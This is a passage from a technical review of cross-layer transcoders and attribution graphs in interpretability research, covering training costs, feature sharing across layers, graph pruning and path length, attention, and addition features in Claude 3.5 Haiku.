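| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9\times10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

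Most of a CLT's weights are in its decoders. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so each CLT feature has one encoder and an average of 13.5 decoders, each with 2,304 weights. Two million such features have about 67 billion weights, many times more than the model itself. Two million PLT features would have about 9 billion.

With equal numbers of features, a CLT therefore has many more weights than PLTs do. In the 18-layer model, a CLT feature has ten vectors on average and a PLT feature has two, so the weights of one CLT would be enough for PLTs with five times as many features. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two at equal training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others. They attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. By their figures, CLTs do have an advantage, but it is less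 uniform than the comparison at equal numbers of features suggests.

CLTs also require more communication between chips. In Anthropic's training code, each chip does the same amount of arithmetic for a CLT as for PLTs but exchanges $L$ times as much data with the other chips.

Much of the arithmetic is avoidable because a standard matrix multiplication includes the decoders of all features, even inactive ones, which contribute nothing. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that skipping the inactive decoders could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but they had not tried it. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that starts with the standard multiplication and switches to one that skips inactive decoders once few enough features are active.

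With this library, Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or about a million in total. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. Storage is another obstacle, because training needs the input and output of every MLP for every token. These took up about 20 terabytes for this run, which compression reduced to about 4. The compression relies on storing each number in 8 bits, which introduces its own reconstruction error of 12.5%.

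Ameisen and colleagues suggest a design with fewer parameters, in which all features share a single linear map between each pair of layers instead of each having a separate decoder for every layer. This might capture most of the benefit of separate decoders. It would work well if all features changed direction across layers in the same way, but the earlier experiments with multi-layer SAEs give some reason to doubt that they do.

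### How far features write across layers

The additional decoders are worth the extra parameters only if features use them. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features in Anthropic's CLTs contributed mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fell somewhere in between.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this in two public CLTs, one for Llama 3.2 1B and one for Gemma 2 2B. Let $d_i^{\,\ell\to m}$ be the decoder through which feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ writes to layer $m$. They calculated the share of the squared decoder length that belongs to later layers:

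$$\frac{\sum_{m>\ell}\|d_i^{\,\ell\to m}\|^2}{\sum_{m\ge\ell}\|d_i^{\,\ell\to m}\|^2}$$

A feature that writes only to its own layer has a share of 0. The merged Copenhagen feature has decoders of length 2, 1 and 1.5, so its share is $(1+2.25)/(4+1+2.25)\approx0.45$.

Features that resembled no single neuron generally had shares above 0.8. Late layers also had a distinct group of features whose encoders closely matched a neuron, and these features had shares around 0.5.

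Shares above 0.8 partly reflect how many later layers a feature can write to, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that features write extensively to those layers. A feature in the first of 16 layers that writes equally strongly to all of them has a share of $15/16$, or 0.94. A feature in the thirteenth layer that writes equally strongly to its own layer and the three after it still has a share of 0.75. A feature can also have a high share while writing to only one later layer. If its decoder for the next layer is twice as long as the one for its own layer, and it writes nowhere else, its share is 0.8.

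Features may also write equally to different layers because their decoders started at similar sizes. Ameisen and colleagues gave all decoders random starting values of the same typical size. If the public CLTs started the same way, a feature that training barely changed would have a high share without having learned anything about later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in some per-layer transcoders they trained, the encoders of features unlike any neuron often stayed close to their random starting directions. Comparing the public CLTs' decoders before and after training would show whether the starting values explain the high shares.

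Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, across the layers they examined, the more closely a feature's encoder matched a neuron, the less the feature wrote to later layers (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the model's own computation. But a neuron writes at only one layer, so a feature that correctly represents computation shared by several layers might also not resemble any single neuron.

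Decoder lengths also don't reflect how often a feature is active. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much each layer's features contribute on real inputs. It does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token. It adds a summary token, whose final vector represents the whole image.

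If $r^{\ell\to m}$ is the part of the predicted MLP output $\hat y^{\,m}$ that comes from features at layer $\ell$, their score for that layer is the average over inputs and tokens of

$$\frac{r^{\ell\to m}\cdot\hat y^{\,m}}{\|\hat y^{\,m}\|^2}$$

The scores for one MLP output add up to 1. In the Copenhagen example, layer 1 would score 1 for all three MLPs, because its merged feature supplies every output.

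For image patches, most of each MLP's predicted output came from features at its own layer. For the summary token, the contributions were spread across many layers, and several early layers contributed at least as much to the last MLP output as the last layer's own features did. A CLT can therefore use its cross-layer decoders much more for some kinds of token than for others within one model.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also compared the CLT with per-layer transcoders by replacing the MLPs in all 12 layers. CLIP then classified images by choosing the best-fitting class name, without any training on those classes. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

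| Dataset | Original model | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens | PLTs, summary token only | CLT, summary token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 61.40 | 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 | 80.46 | 80.86 |

Neither kind of transcoder was clearly better. The PLTs lost less accuracy when they replaced the MLPs for all tokens, but the CLT did slightly better when the replacement affected only the summary token. The small effect of that replacement is less surprising because the original MLPs still processed all the patches.

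This result may not carry over to language models, where Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs were better replacements. The comparison also left little room for one of a CLT's main advantages, because both kinds of transcoder used up to 128 active features per token in every layer. If a feature at layer 1 predicted part of the output at layers 2 and 3, training did not reward the CLT for using fewer features in those later layers.

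### Sharing out active features among layers

A CLT with a fixed number of active features per layer cannot use fewer in layers that need few and more in layers that need many. JumpReLU lets this number vary between layers, but it controls the total only indirectly, through a penalty. Researchers may have to train a CLT several times with different penalties to reach the sparsity they want.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fix the total number of active features per token and let training determine how many each layer gets. They score each feature by multiplying its encoder output (or zero, if the output is negative) by the length of its joined decoders. The score measures how much the feature would write to all layers combined. They rank the features from all layers together, keep those with the highest scores and set the rest to zero.

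Suppose three layers share a budget of three active features. Two features in layer 1 score 5 and 4, one in layer 2 scores 3, and one in layer 3 scores 1. A method that allows one feature per layer keeps those with scores 5, 3 and 1. Cross-Layer TopK keeps the three with the highest scores across all layers, which are 5, 4 and 3, so no feature in layer 3 is active.

Zhuo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Each CLT had 32,768 features per layer and a target of 360 active features per token, or ten per layer on average. The table shows the share of the variance in MLP outputs that each CLT did not explain, and the share of dead features, meaning those not active in the last 8.2 million training tokens.

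| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | not reported |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget of active features across all layers and all tokens in a training batch. When the CLT is used on a single text, there is no such batch, so each feature needs a fixed threshold instead. The estimated thresholds were too high, especially for rare features, and the number of active features fell to 289.

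Sharing the budget among layers reduced the unexplained variance by only 0.57 percentage points compared with Per-Layer TopK. The difference from JumpReLU is much larger, but that baseline missed its target of 360 active features, and two fifths of its features were dead. It also used a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's, which pulls the number of active features towards a target. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the original CLT recipe would have performed.

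Cross-Layer TopK assigned 12–14 active features to each of most layers from 10 to 22, where MLP outputs were hardest to predict, and only 0.9 to the last layer. Layer 3 received 13.8 even though the outputs of early layers were easy to predict, which would make sense if its features also help predict the outputs of later layers. Zhuo and colleagues likewise attribute the small numbers in the last layers partly to contributions from features in earlier layers. The number of active CLT features at a layer is therefore a poor measure of how much computation the model performs there.

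The new distribution improved the predictions in the first 27 layers but made them worse in the last nine, by up to 2.2 percentage points. Averaged over prompts, the method still gave more complete attribution graphs than the alternatives.

A fixed number of active features also simplifies sparse decoding. On 128 GPUs, a training step took 0.355 seconds instead of 1.025, a 2.9-fold speedup. This benefit doesn't depend on sharing the budget between layers, since Per-Layer TopK also fixes the number of active features.

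Adding features to a cross-layer transcoder lowers its unexplained variance, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowered it by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If the first trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 75 times as many features, far beyond the tested range of 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer.

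### Public CLTs and later designs

As of late 2026, CLTs are publicly available for open models including Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. The Llama CLT has 32,768 features per layer and the Gemma CLT has 16,384. All three models are small enough to run without a large laboratory's resources. Draye and colleagues list releasing CLTs for larger models as future work.

Researchers can train their own cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with CLT-Forge or several other libraries. Draye and colleagues mention one from EleutherAI for TopK CLTs and others for small models such as GPT-2. CLT-Forge passes its trained CLTs to Circuit-Tracer, a separate open-source library that computes attribution graphs and intervenes on features.

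Ameisen and colleagues expected that better methods than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) would probably follow, and they stressed that the same kind of analysis can use per-layer transcoders or even neurons. Later proposals from researchers at AI companies keep different amounts of the CLT design. Zhuo and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, keep the encoders and cross-layer decoders but change how the CLT selects its active features.

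Shabalin and Piotrowski question whether learned features add enough to justify replacing neurons. They are cautiously optimistic about building graphs from neurons and then grouping related neurons across layers. Such a group could show a repeated operation once while still recording what each layer wrote.

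## How attribution graphs collapse repeated features

A CLT describes how a model's MLPs behave on text in general. To study the model's answer to one prompt, researchers use the CLT to build an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature active on that prompt contributed to later features and to the output. A signal that several layers strengthen can appear as a single node in this graph.

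### Turning one prompt into a linear sum

Ameisen and colleagues first fit the replacement model to the prompt under study, so that the CLT's errors don't compound from layer to layer. They run the original model on that prompt and record the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction at every layer and token position. They then add these differences to the replacement model as constants. If the MLP in layer 2 writes $c$ for "Copenhagen" and the CLT predicts only $0.9c$, the missing $0.1c$ is added to the residual stream as an error term.

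They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scale at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each position reads from every other position, and normalisation divides the stream by the scale. Both quantities normally depend nonlinearly on the stream. When they are fixed, attention moves information in fixed proportions and normalisation multiplies the stream by a constant. The features already contain the nonlinearity of the MLPs, so everything between one feature and the next is linear.

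The input to a feature $t$, before it applies its threshold, is therefore a sum of separate contributions:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The sources $s$ are token embeddings, features in earlier layers and error terms. If a Denmark feature receives 3 from a Copenhagen feature, 1 from an embedding, −0.5 from a Croatia feature and 0.5 from an error term, its input is exactly 4. The graph has a node for each source and for each likely next token, and each edge is the contribution of one node to another.

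Error nodes have no inputs, so an explanation that leads back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues found an extreme case when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that used scrambled words to disguise a request for malware. Almost all the nodes at those words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Similar graphs existed before CLTs. Dunefsky and colleagues built theirs with per-layer transcoders. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that combining transcoders with fixed attention gives a strictly linear graph for a given input, without approximating any nonlinear function.

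The fitted model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on the prompt it was fitted to. It would do so even with a poor CLT, because the error terms make up any difference. The match is therefore not evidence that the features follow the original model's real steps.

### One edge for several layers

Suppose feature $s$ reads at layer $\ell_s$ and feature $t$ reads at a later layer $\ell_t$. The edge between them is

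$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{m=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\left(d_s^{\,\ell_s\to m}\right)^{\top} J_{m\to\ell_t}\,e_t$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\,\ell_s\to m}$ is its decoder for layer $m$, and $e_t$ is the encoder of $t$. The matrix $J_{m\to\ell_t}$ adds up all the linear routes from layer $m$ at the source's position to layer $\ell_t$ at the target's position. A signal can stay in the stream or move through attention heads, but routes through other features don't count. If both features are at the same position and attention plays no part, $J$ is the identity matrix, apart from normalisation.

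The sum over $m$ combines everything the feature writes before layer $\ell_t$. In the earlier amplification chain, the merged Copenhagen feature had an activation of 1 and decoders $2c$, $c$ and $1.5c$. A Denmark lookup that reads $c$ at layer 4 receives one edge from the Copenhagen feature, with weight $2+1+1.5=4.5$. A lookup at layer 3 would receive an edge of only 3, because the third write comes too late.

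With per-layer transcoders, the lookup at layer 4 receives the same total through three edges of 2, 1 and 1.5. Three more edges connect the Copenhagen features to one another, and a seventh connects the embedding to the first of them. The CLT graph has only two edges, one from the embedding to the merged feature and one from that feature to the lookup.

A researcher can still recover the three separate amounts from the merged feature's decoders, but not whether one write depended on another.

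### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. They put these shares in a matrix $A$ and define the strength of a path as the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ then covers all paths with two edges, $A^3$ all paths with three, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

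$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's importance is its influence on the output. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the researchers weight each by its probability.

Default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The table shows the effect of different node thresholds on one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input the remaining graph explains.

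| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that influences a node may be suppressing it. If a node receives +4 from one feature and −3 from another, the two features count for 57% and 43% of its input, although the net input is 1.

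Pruning can also keep a merged feature where it would have removed the separate features. Ten parallel features in different layers might each have an influence of 0.05, too little to survive pruning, while a single feature that replaces all ten would have an influence of 0.5.

### Path length in a toy chain

Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's complexity by the average length of the paths from the embeddings to the output. They measure length in edges and weight each path by its strength. A path of length 1 goes directly from an embedding to the output, and a path of length 2 passes through one feature.

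A hypothetical chain has three Copenhagen features, C1, C2 and C3, in successive layers. C1 reads only the embedding. C2 takes half its input from the embedding and half from C1. C3 takes a quarter from the embedding, a quarter from C1 and half from C2. The output takes a quarter from C1, a quarter from C2 and half from C3.

| Path length | Features on the path | Combined strength |
|---|---|---|
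| 2 | C1, C2 or C3 alone | $0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5$ |
| 3 | C1 and C2, C1 and C3, or C2 and C3 | $3 \times 0.125 = 0.375$ |
| 4 | C1, C2 and C3 | $0.125$ |

The average path length is $2\times0.5 + 3\times0.375 + 4\times0.125 = 2.625$. If a CLT merges the three features into one, the only path runs from the embedding through that feature to the output, and the average falls to 2.

Merging the three features into one shortens the average path less than might be expected, because half of the influence already passed through a single feature. Merging shortens the average most when each feature depends mainly on the one before it. If C2 took input only from C1, C3 only from C2, and the output only from C3, the average path length would fall from 4 to 2.

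### The Copenhagen features

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLT and PLT graphs on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using 10 million features of each type for their 18-layer model. The PLT graph contained a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replaced the whole path.

The average length of the paths in a graph was 3.7 with PLTs and 2.3 with the CLT. These values probably describe this one prompt, since Ameisen and colleagues list them next to links to the two Zagreb graphs and plot averages over many prompts separately, but they don't say so explicitly. CLTs also gave shorter paths across the larger set of prompts.

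The PLT graph also included the exchange mentioned earlier, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, but the CLT graph did not. Information only moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a Denmark feature strengthened Copenhagen features in later layers, which then strengthened Denmark features in layers above them.

A Copenhagen feature that reads at layer 1 can't take part in such an exchange, because its activation is fixed before any Denmark feature appears. Its decoders only predict how much "Copenhagen" the later MLPs will write. Suppressing the Denmark features should therefore weaken later Copenhagen features according to the PLT graph, but leave the layer-1 features and all their writes unchanged according to the CLT graph.

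PLTs also only approximate the MLPs, so the exchange in the PLT graph may not exist in the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the CLT mechanistically unfaithful here only if the exchange does occur in the original model. They still see an advantage in merging, because it removes duplicates without later clustering and makes the graph less vulnerable to a missing feature.

### How much of an answer the graph explains

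Suppose that, in the toy chain, the PLT at layer 2 never learned C2. C2's contribution then becomes an error node with no inputs, and the graph can trace only half of the output's influence back to the embedding, because the other half came through C2. With a merged feature, the graph has no such link that could go missing.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure these gaps. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from embeddings rather than error nodes. It is 0.5 in the chain without C2. The completeness score gives partial credit for each step by measuring how much of the nodes' input comes from features or embeddings, with more weight on nodes that have more influence. In that chain, the output still receives 75% of its direct input from known features, and C3 receives half of its input from known sources.

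One of their examples is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

| Graph | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These values, too, probably come from the linked example graphs. Ameisen and colleagues report averages over 260 short passages in a separate plot. In that plot, switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the graphs more than any other change. Adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

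Path length could explain why the telephone graphs have very different replacement scores despite nearly the same completeness. If the graph accounts for about 80% of the input at every step, a path of length $k$ keeps $0.8^k$ of its influence. With the average path lengths from the Copenhagen graphs, this gives $0.8^{2.3}\approx0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$ for the PLTs, close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37. This is only a rough illustration because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the CLT's higher replacement score may come mostly from having fewer steps, and hardly at all from accounting for more of the input at each step.

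If so, merging raises the replacement score whether or not the merging is correct. A CLT that wrongly combined two real steps would also shorten the path and lose less influence to errors. The score is useful for measuring how much of a graph is traceable, but it doesn't show whether the model takes the shorter path.

Errors also affect the measured path lengths, because the average includes only paths that start at an embedding. In the toy chain without C2, the remaining paths have an average length of 2.25 instead of 2.625. Long paths are more likely to contain an error, so the reported average of 3.7 may understate the true length of the PLT paths.

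In a joint post from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with roughly equal numbers of parameters. On 260 prompts for GPT-2, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, though PLTs were not dramatically worse. Results for Llama 3.2 1B were similar. Because the parameter counts were roughly equal, the CLTs' advantage doesn't come only from the extra parameters in their additional decoders.

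They also found that imitating the model's output more closely does not always raise the replacement score. When they fine-tuned a type of PLT so that its replacement model better matched GPT-2's predictions, the divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Duplicates that remain

A cross-layer transcoder merges work across layers when one feature can predict all of it, but it may still learn several similar features. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital". In other texts, they respond to different capitalisations and contexts of the word, but in this prompt only its first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

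The researchers group related nodes by hand into supernodes. Depending on what they want to show, they look for features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. Ideally, the members of a supernode strengthen one another and push later nodes in the same direction. Supernodes vary a lot in size. In the "DAG" graph, the supernode that promotes a "D" in the right place has six features, while the one that promotes an "A" has one.

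Here, features belong together if they play the same role on one prompt, which is a different criterion from direction, activity or function. So on a prompt about capital letters, the three "Digital" features might need to stay separate.

Grouping C1, C2 and C3 in the toy chain into a supernode would shorten the path to 2, just as merging them does. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edges into a supernode by giving more weight to members that receive more of their input from outside the supernode. C1, C2 and C3 would have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Unlike a merged CLT feature, a supernode keeps its members, so a reader can open it to check the grouping and see that C2 depends on C1.

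Manual grouping takes a lot of work, probably loses information and relies on the researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to cluster features automatically by decoder or by edges, but neither approach produced all the groups they needed. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes another attempt, which measures how features respond to additional prompts about particular concepts, then uses fixed thresholds to classify each feature's role.

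### The greater-than task in GPT-2

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests attribution graphs on a task that Hanna and colleagues had already studied. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small using 100 million tokens. The CLT had 49,152 features in each of the model's 12 layers (589,824 in all), with 79 active features per token and a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely outputs. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts. For each feature, they summed its decoders across all layers and calculated which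 years the sum promoted.

Several features were clearly relevant, but few performed a general comparison. The feature with the largest effect on the answer "18" promoted numbers above 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years from about 06 to 14 and promoted numbers from 10 to about 30. A third responded only to 11.

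Some influential features followed rules that don't fit the task. One promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was active just before the second half of a contrast, as on "and" in "pros and cons". Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

The replication supports the claim that a CLT can find relevant features without a long series of hand-designed experiments. It is weaker evidence about repetition, because Goodfire did not compare the CLT with PLTs. Goodfire also did not group similar features into supernodes, and the resulting graph had a dense cluster of features between the starting year and the answer.

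In this case, the CLT split the "greater than" operation into separate features for different input ranges, even though it combines each feature's writes across layers. In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues say this narrowness probably results from training for sparsity. A feature specialised for starting years near 11 may be able to replace several general ones on those inputs, so fewer features are active. Removing duplicates across layers can therefore leave, or even create, many related features across inputs.

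Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, so selecting them over many prompts might give clearer results. For many features, the years they promoted did not match the texts that activated them most. Goodfire suspects this is because the calculation treats each feature alone and ignores its effects through other features.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head determines which positions to read from and transforms the information it reads. An attribution graph includes the transformation but treats the choice of positions as given. It can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the head read from the first word.

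Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output. An induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. The graph omits this match, which is the interesting part of the computation.

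Each edge also adds up all the routes through attention. With 12 heads per layer and five layers between two features, a signal can stay where it is or pass through one of 12 heads at each layer. That makes $13^5$, or more than 370,000, routes, without counting the different positions it could visit. If heads in several layers copy the same information, the graph shows only one edge, so readers can't see the repetition.

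Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads look. Before a head turns its scores into an attention pattern, the score for a pair of positions depends on the stream at the query position, which does the reading, and the key position, from which it reads. If both streams are sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

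$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{q}\,z_j^{k}\left(d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $z_i^q$ and $z_j^k$ are feature activations at the query and the key, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix made from the head's weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the head's attention score for that key.

In the Sally example, Haiku first marked "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". The heads responsible attended from a first name to the title before it and copied information about "Aunt" to "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

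They had to intervene on about 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stopped attending to "Sally", heads in later layers compensated. This fits their finding that intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough when they froze the attention patterns of the others. Several heads therefore seem able to do similar work, as in the earlier self-repair experiments, but the original graph showed none of this.

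The extension makes it harder to keep features merged across layers. Kamath and colleagues used a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer and connected only neighbouring layers, so that they could identify which heads carried each edge. A feature that persists through ten layers can then once again appear ten times in the graph. Contributions through the MLPs are also no longer linear, so those measured on one prompt may not hold for others.

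Other groups have continued this work. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University added attention nodes to graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. But Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) say in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token are still lacking.

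### Attention features in several layers

Attention may repeat work across layers much as MLPs do. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested this on an 18-layer model using value vectors, which contain the information that heads can move. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these had the clearest induction heads. They trained a separate SAE on each layer's value vectors and a third on the value vectors of both layers together.

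The joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined to reach the same error. One would expect roughly this if most features occurred in both layers, since the separate SAEs would then count them twice. Jermyn and colleagues regard the result as significant evidence that attention represents features across layers, though they call all their findings preliminary.

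Some of this repetition could come from features persisting in the residual stream. Heads compute their value vectors from the stream, so a "Sally" feature that enters at layer 2 and stays there can appear in the values at both layers 4 and 10. Two heads may therefore have access to the same information even if they don't both move it, or move it for different reasons.

Jermyn and colleagues also found that features seem to be spread over several heads within a layer. They trained one transcoder that could move each feature using a combination of heads, and another that could use only one head per feature. At the same error, the second usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features were harder to interpret.

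Graphs built from a CLT and features that predict attention outputs across several layers were somewhat simpler than graphs built from a CLT and separate attention SAEs. This modestly supports merging attention features too. Merging them doesn't explain why heads attend where they do, so a graph with fewer attention nodes could still omit the match between the two mentions of "Aunt".

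## One operation used in many contexts

Besides repeating work across layers, a model can use one set of weights for many different prompts. For example, a single feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active when the model has to add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Training has to produce such a feature only once, and the model can then use it for a plain sum, a table of measurements or a journal citation.

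An attribution graph covers one prompt, so researchers can see this kind of reuse only by comparing prompts or examining the weights. Whether they see it also depends on the dictionary. If a CLT has one feature for additions in sums and another for additions in citations, the two graphs share no addition feature, even if the model uses the same neurons for both.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers usually have to guess what a feature does from a sample of text, but these plots cover every input of this form, so they fully describe the feature's function within this domain.

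Haiku's answer comes from several parallel paths. One of them finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature, which the researchers write as "_6 + _9", and this activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum, using a lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for sums near 92. A further path has intermediate precision.

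Among the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95. The rough estimate can therefore be wrong by almost 5 in either direction and the answer will still be right. People learn a different method at school, in which they add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that Haiku nevertheless described the school method when asked how it got the answer. They traced the answer "95" in that conversation and found the same input, lookup and sum features as when Haiku was given the sum alone.

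The 18-layer research model has similar families of features, but they are less precise. It gets 98.6% of these sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

### Why one feature cannot detect every sum

The parallelogram constraint, which ruled out a one-step detector for matching capitals and countries, also explains the lookup features. If a feature adds up one contribution from each number's last digit and is active for both 6+9 and 7+8, it must also be active for 6+8 or 7+9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. So no such feature can detect all the sums ending in 5, and only those, directly from the digits.

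A feature for a single pair avoids this problem. If the 6 and the 9 each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only when both are present. A later feature for "ends in 5" can combine the outputs of five lookups (0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9 and 7+8). Covering every pair of digits, ignoring order, would take 55 lookups.

The constraint also applies to the lookup feature, which responds to both 6+9 and 9+6. If it only added one contribution from each position, it would also have to be active for 6+6 or 9+9. To exclude those sums, it must depend on earlier features. Haiku's graph does contain such features between the numbers and the lookup, including "add something ending in 9".

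The model's neurons also apply a nonlinearity to a sum of inputs, so the same constraint applies to them as to CLT features. The model therefore has to split addition into special cases to some extent, and the split doesn't come only from how researchers trained the dictionary.

### What happens when researchers suppress a path

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal activation. Suppressing the feature for either last digit also suppressed the "_6 + _9" lookup and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted that estimate but left the last-digit features mostly intact.

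With the "ends in 6" feature suppressed, Haiku output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9. With the "ends in 9" feature suppressed, it output 91, not a number ending in 2 as 6+6 would give. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

These changes in the answer are better evidence than the changes in intermediate features. The intervention method uses the same linear connections from which the researchers built the graph, so it nearly guarantees that suppressing a feature weakens the features it feeds directly, but it doesn't guarantee any particular final answer.

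### The same lookup outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues looked for other texts in which the "_6 + _9" feature was active. One was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurement periods had lasted 38–39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. Another was a table in which a cost rose from $26,880 to $35,820, so the thousands increased by 9, from 26 to 35.

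The feature was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. The last two digits of that year are again the sum of 36 and 59. The graph for this citation contained five features that the researchers recognised from plain sums. It also contained two groups of features for the journal's founding date, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for years ending in 0.

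Replacing the "_6 + _9" lookup with "_9 + _9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The lookup had little direct effect on the output and acted mostly through the later sum features. The swap shows that the lookup contributes to the predicted year. Its activity in both sums and citations would not be enough to show this, because a feature can be active without doing anything useful.

Haiku can also use a lookup's result as an intermediate step. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 promote the answer 9 by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4+5 features also contribute to the answer 27.

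It is unclear how Haiku determines that a citation calls for addition, and which numbers to add. The published examples are also successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The citation example shows that this kind of reuse occurs, but it gives little evidence of how common it is.

### Antonyms in three languages

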